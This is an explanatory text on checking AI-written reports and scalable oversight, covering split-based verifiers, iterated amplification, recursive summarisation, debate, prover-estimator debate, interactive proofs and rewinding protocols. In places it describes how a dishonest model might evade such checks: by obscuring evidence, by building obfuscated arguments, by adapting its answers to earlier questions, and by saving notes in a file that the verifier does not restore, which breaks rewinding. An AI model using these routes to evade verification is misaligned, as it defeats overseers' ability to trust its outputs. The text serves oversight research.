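Zhang and colleagues built a verifier that handles the two cases separately, using the same model that wrote the drafts. One part checks competing answers against the source files, while the other looks for evidence against answers that all the drafts share. In their example, two drafts take a company's revenue from an outdated report and a third takes it from the final one, so the disagreement leads to the right figure. But all three give the amount in dollars instead of euros, and only a check of the shared answer can find that error.

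A single draft scored an average of 49.6 on five sets of workplace tasks. Revising the draft after checking only disagreements raised the average to 54.3, checking only shared answers raised it to 52.6, and doing both raised it to 56.1. The verifier still approved some shared errors. In about 70% of these cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

People could use the same method to decide where to look, although the study didn't test that. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) similarly proposes sending people ambiguous claims and those on which tools disagree or reach no conclusion. It warns that a claim will appear to have no problems if every tool misreads it the same way. A reviewer should therefore reserve some checks for important claims that nobody disputes, and trace each one to the final figure or conclusion, including its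 unit and date.

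## Recursive splitting and debate as oversight

Most checks described so far assume that a person could judge any claim in a report, given enough time. Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that is too long or too difficult for the supervisor to fully check unaided. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed two methods of scalable oversight, which differ mainly in how they arrive at the unit of verification. Recursive splitting divides the work until every part is small enough for a person to judge. In debate, two models argue about an answer until a single disputed point remains, and the person judges that point.

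### Splitting a question until a person can answer it

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call their version of recursive splitting iterated amplification. It trains a model with a person's help:

1. The person breaks a question into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
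4. The model learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle starts again with harder questions.

One example is a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The question is split into smaller ones that each depend on less of the document, so nobody has to read all of it. The person judges only one question at a time, together with the answers to its parts.

Recursive splitting works only if the task can be split, a person can judge each part with little context, and small errors don't grow as the answers are combined. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks that are easy to split. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after many identical shuffles. To find its position after 32 shuffles, it could find the position after 16 and then apply 16 more. The model learned almost as fast as it did when trained on correct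 answers. But a fixed program did the splitting, so the test doesn't show that people can split real questions.

Even in these tasks, accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because each correct answer depends on several correct answers below it. Small losses can add up over many questions, as they do over the claims in a long report. A person who notices that two answers conflict could prevent some of these failures.

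Suppose the record of the Harlow bridge ran to thousands of pages. To check the £3 million variant, the supervisor could ask what the repair cost, and a copy of the model would find £2 million in the relevant pages. The supervisor could discover the misleading order by asking "When and why did it close?", which gets the answer "in January, after a collision", but not by asking "Was the bridge closed to lorries?", which only gets "yes". The urgent rating is easier to miss, because if one copy reports only that the inspection found two cracks, nobody who relies on that answer will learn about the rating.

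### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried recursive splitting on whole novels with GPT-3. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the joined summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the book. Each summary was five to ten times shorter than its input. The people giving feedback compared each summary only with its direct input, so above the lowest level they never saw the novel's text. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

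For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but on average its summaries were clearly worse than human ones. Ratings were also lower for whole books than for any of the separate summarising tasks. Wu and colleagues explain that the final summary contains the errors from every level.

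Some errors came from the way the method divided the text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which saw only part of the chapter, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues also point out that small signs of growing love or resentment can add up to a major theme, although each is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

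GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once. Current models can read a whole novel, so they should make fewer mistakes of this kind. But a person who sees only the direct input still can't catch the ones that remain. The intermediate summaries do help a reviewer trace a suspicious statement back to a passage in the book.

People can also struggle to judge parts in isolation. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

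### Letting the debaters find the point to judge

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave more true and useful information, and that model receives the reward. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose a model, Alice, does a 1,000-step calculation and an opponent, Bob, disputes the result. Alice states the value she had halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. They divide that half in the same way, and after ten rounds only one step is left. That step becomes the unit of verification, and the judge doesn't need to see the other 999. When the debate is about a long document, the debaters can show the judge short passages, provided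 they can't falsify them.

If Alice defends the £3 million variant of the bridge report, Bob can reveal the line in the record that gives £2 million. If she defends the original report, he can reveal the January collision or the urgent rating. Alice might reply that the report never blames the inspection for the closure, and the judge would then have to decide what readers would infer from the order of the sentences. Debate can therefore expose omissions and errors that no single claim contains, because Bob has read the record and gains by pointing them out.

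However, a debate gives one verdict, based on one point. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, a debater who switches to another argument loses, so Bob would choose one fault and not mention the other. An editor who wants a list of faults needs several debates. The editor also can't estimate an error rate from the results, because Bob looks for the weakest point instead of a typical one.

### Judges who see only part of the evidence

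Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two agents that could see the whole image argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy without debate | Judge's accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

Four pixels chosen in a debate helped the judge much more than two extra pixels without a debate. But part of the gain may come from an easier question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge in a debate as choosing only between the two digits that the agents claimed, whereas the classifier alone had to choose among ten.

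Zhang and colleagues also summarise experiments from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. Human and model judges were less accurate with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with debate. In the experiment with human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring up that evidence.

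How little a judge needs to read is also a mathematical question. In the model used by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts them all or gives the number of a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, the result of the step and its two inputs. If a computation has m steps, this takes at most

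log₂ m + 3

bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. The researchers prove that the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the input's length for every problem that a debate of manageable length can settle. They also prove that no method can do much better if the answer depends on the whole input.

A reader who checks claims at random has to read far more. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong step if there is one.

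### When nobody can find the false step

Without unlimited computing power, Bob may know an argument is wrong but be unable to say where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues explain it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

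Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that she is wrong. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but to identify it, Bob would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for numbers this large. If he guesses, Alice divides the chosen range again. If only one of the ten claims is false each time, Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving three rounds by guessing.

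Like the author in the preface paradox, Bob is sure there is a mistake but can't point to it. Letting him win whenever he insists that an error exists would not solve the problem, because he could say the same about a correct argument. An earlier remedy, from 2024, requires the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. This solves the problem but gives up the advantage of discussing only a small part of a long argument.

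### Probabilities instead of accusations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own remedy no longer asks Bob to find the error. In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who only gives probabilities:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
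3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. If his new estimates conflict with his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains and he loses.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict replaces Bob's estimates in the calculation of the reward.

Alice's reward in the last round is

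s × (v − p),

where p is Bob's probability, v is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 otherwise, and s is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right".

In the prime number example, suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob can reject Alice's conclusion without identifying the false claim by giving each of her claims a probability of 90% and adding that they can't all be true. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is zero. To gain on average, she would have to know better than Bob where the error is.

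The main theorem covers claims that Alice splits d times in succession, and uses a number ρ that measures how sensitive each conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. It has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a split with a low enough sensitivity, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a small number chosen in advance.

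A prover who answers 70% of the questions correctly can therefore earn at most 70% of the amount guaranteed to an honest one, plus η. Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the bound on the extra amount includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few subclaims.

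The condition on sensitivity, called ρ-stability, is that if each subanswer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. Suppose the question is whether most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4, however many studies there are. But if the question is whether all 100 claims in a report are true, a single mistake changes the answer and ρ is 100.

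When stability is low, training can take on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. A proof with 1,024 steps, split in half ten times, has a ρ of 2 at each level, so it could take about 1,000 debates, roughly as many as there are steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and their own protocol for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

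Only completeness depends on stability. If Alice can find only unstable splits, she may lose with a correct argument, but she still doesn't gain by making false ones. The guarantee concerns average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. Systematic mistakes by the people who judge the last claim remain an open problem. The paper has no experiments. Its July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability with conditional probabilities.

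### A person questioning a single model

Someone who uses one chatbot has no opposing model. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the conversation as an interactive proof, a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be dishonest. In each round, the person asks for a detail and checks it. Two bounds describe the errors that can occur:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
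- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

A false claim then passes a round with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim after one failed check and accepts it once the product of these bounds falls to a chosen limit, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most that limit, even if the model adapts its answers to the questions. A true claim must also pass every round, so if a is the lowest chance that the model gives an adequate answer, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of a × c over all rounds.

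In their example, a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. If the schedule has a single conflict, each check has only a 1% chance of landing on it, so q is 0.99. With c at 0.9 and a limit of 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Going through the full list twice would take only 200 checks and miss the conflict 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent. The 332 random rounds, each with a 10% chance of a mistake, also reduce a correct schedule's guaranteed chance of acceptance to practically zero.

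Small checks work better when each one can reveal an error anywhere in the result. To check the product of two matrices, a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random vector and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full recalculation, allowing the same total effort for each approach. They aim to accept at most 5% of false results and at least 90% of true ones.

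| Review | False results accepted, at most | True results accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full recalculation | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both targets, but the researchers assumed how reliable people are at each task and didn't measure it. If the full recalculation takes half as much concentration as they assumed, it meets both targets too.

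For a long report, the difficulty is finding checks with a known q. Checking randomly chosen claims from the bridge report can't reveal that the crack rating is missing, so the items sampled would also have to include required facts and likely inferences.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one model questioned another freely, without checks of this kind. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of 47 wrong first answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 without change, and 101 of 151 correct ones. On questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the correct ones. Stronger models now exist, but this result shows that a verifier can question a model and still fail to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

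### Rewinding the model between questions

A dishonest model can adapt its answers to earlier questions. Guan and colleagues prevent this by restoring the model to a saved state, so that it has no memory of the previous question. Unlike ordinary debate, their method doesn't assume that one of the models is honest.

One protocol checks a computation that repeatedly consults an outside source, such as a database or a person's judgement. The model first commits to a record of the whole computation, including the answers it says it received. The verifier asks for a small part of this record, rewinds the model to the point just after it committed, and asks for another part. The verifier uses some questions to check whether the computation follows from the recorded answers, and others to compare a random sample of those answers with the outside source.

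The sample can be small because Guan and colleagues require the result to be robust, meaning it stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the outside answers change. A model that reports a wrong result but otherwise computes correctly must therefore have falsified more than that fraction of the answers. If ε is 5%, checking 59 random answers has at least a 95% chance of finding a false one, whether there are a thousand answers or a million.

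The number of outside answers the verifier has to check is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't grow with the length of the computation. After reading the description of the computation once, the verifier needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε. An honest model needs time roughly proportional to the length of the computation.

In an experiment, the computation ran a classifier on up to 67 million partial views of a handwritten digit and took a majority vote. The verifier called the classifier only about 76 times and, for the largest computations, took about an eighth as long as repeating the whole computation. Producing the proof took about 60 times as long as the computation itself. The task was also unusually easy to check, since the verifier could have estimated the majority from a similar number of random views without any proof.

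Requiring robustness rules out many of the verdicts that a reviewer of a report needs. If one false claim makes a 100-claim report fail, changing 1% of the answers can change the result, so ε must be below 1% and the method saves no real work over checking every claim. It works better for judging whether most of the evidence supports a conclusion, provided the evidence isn't almost evenly divided. Rewinding must also erase any record of earlier questions that the model could use. If an AI agent can save notes in a file that the verifier doesn't restore, the guarantee no longer holds.
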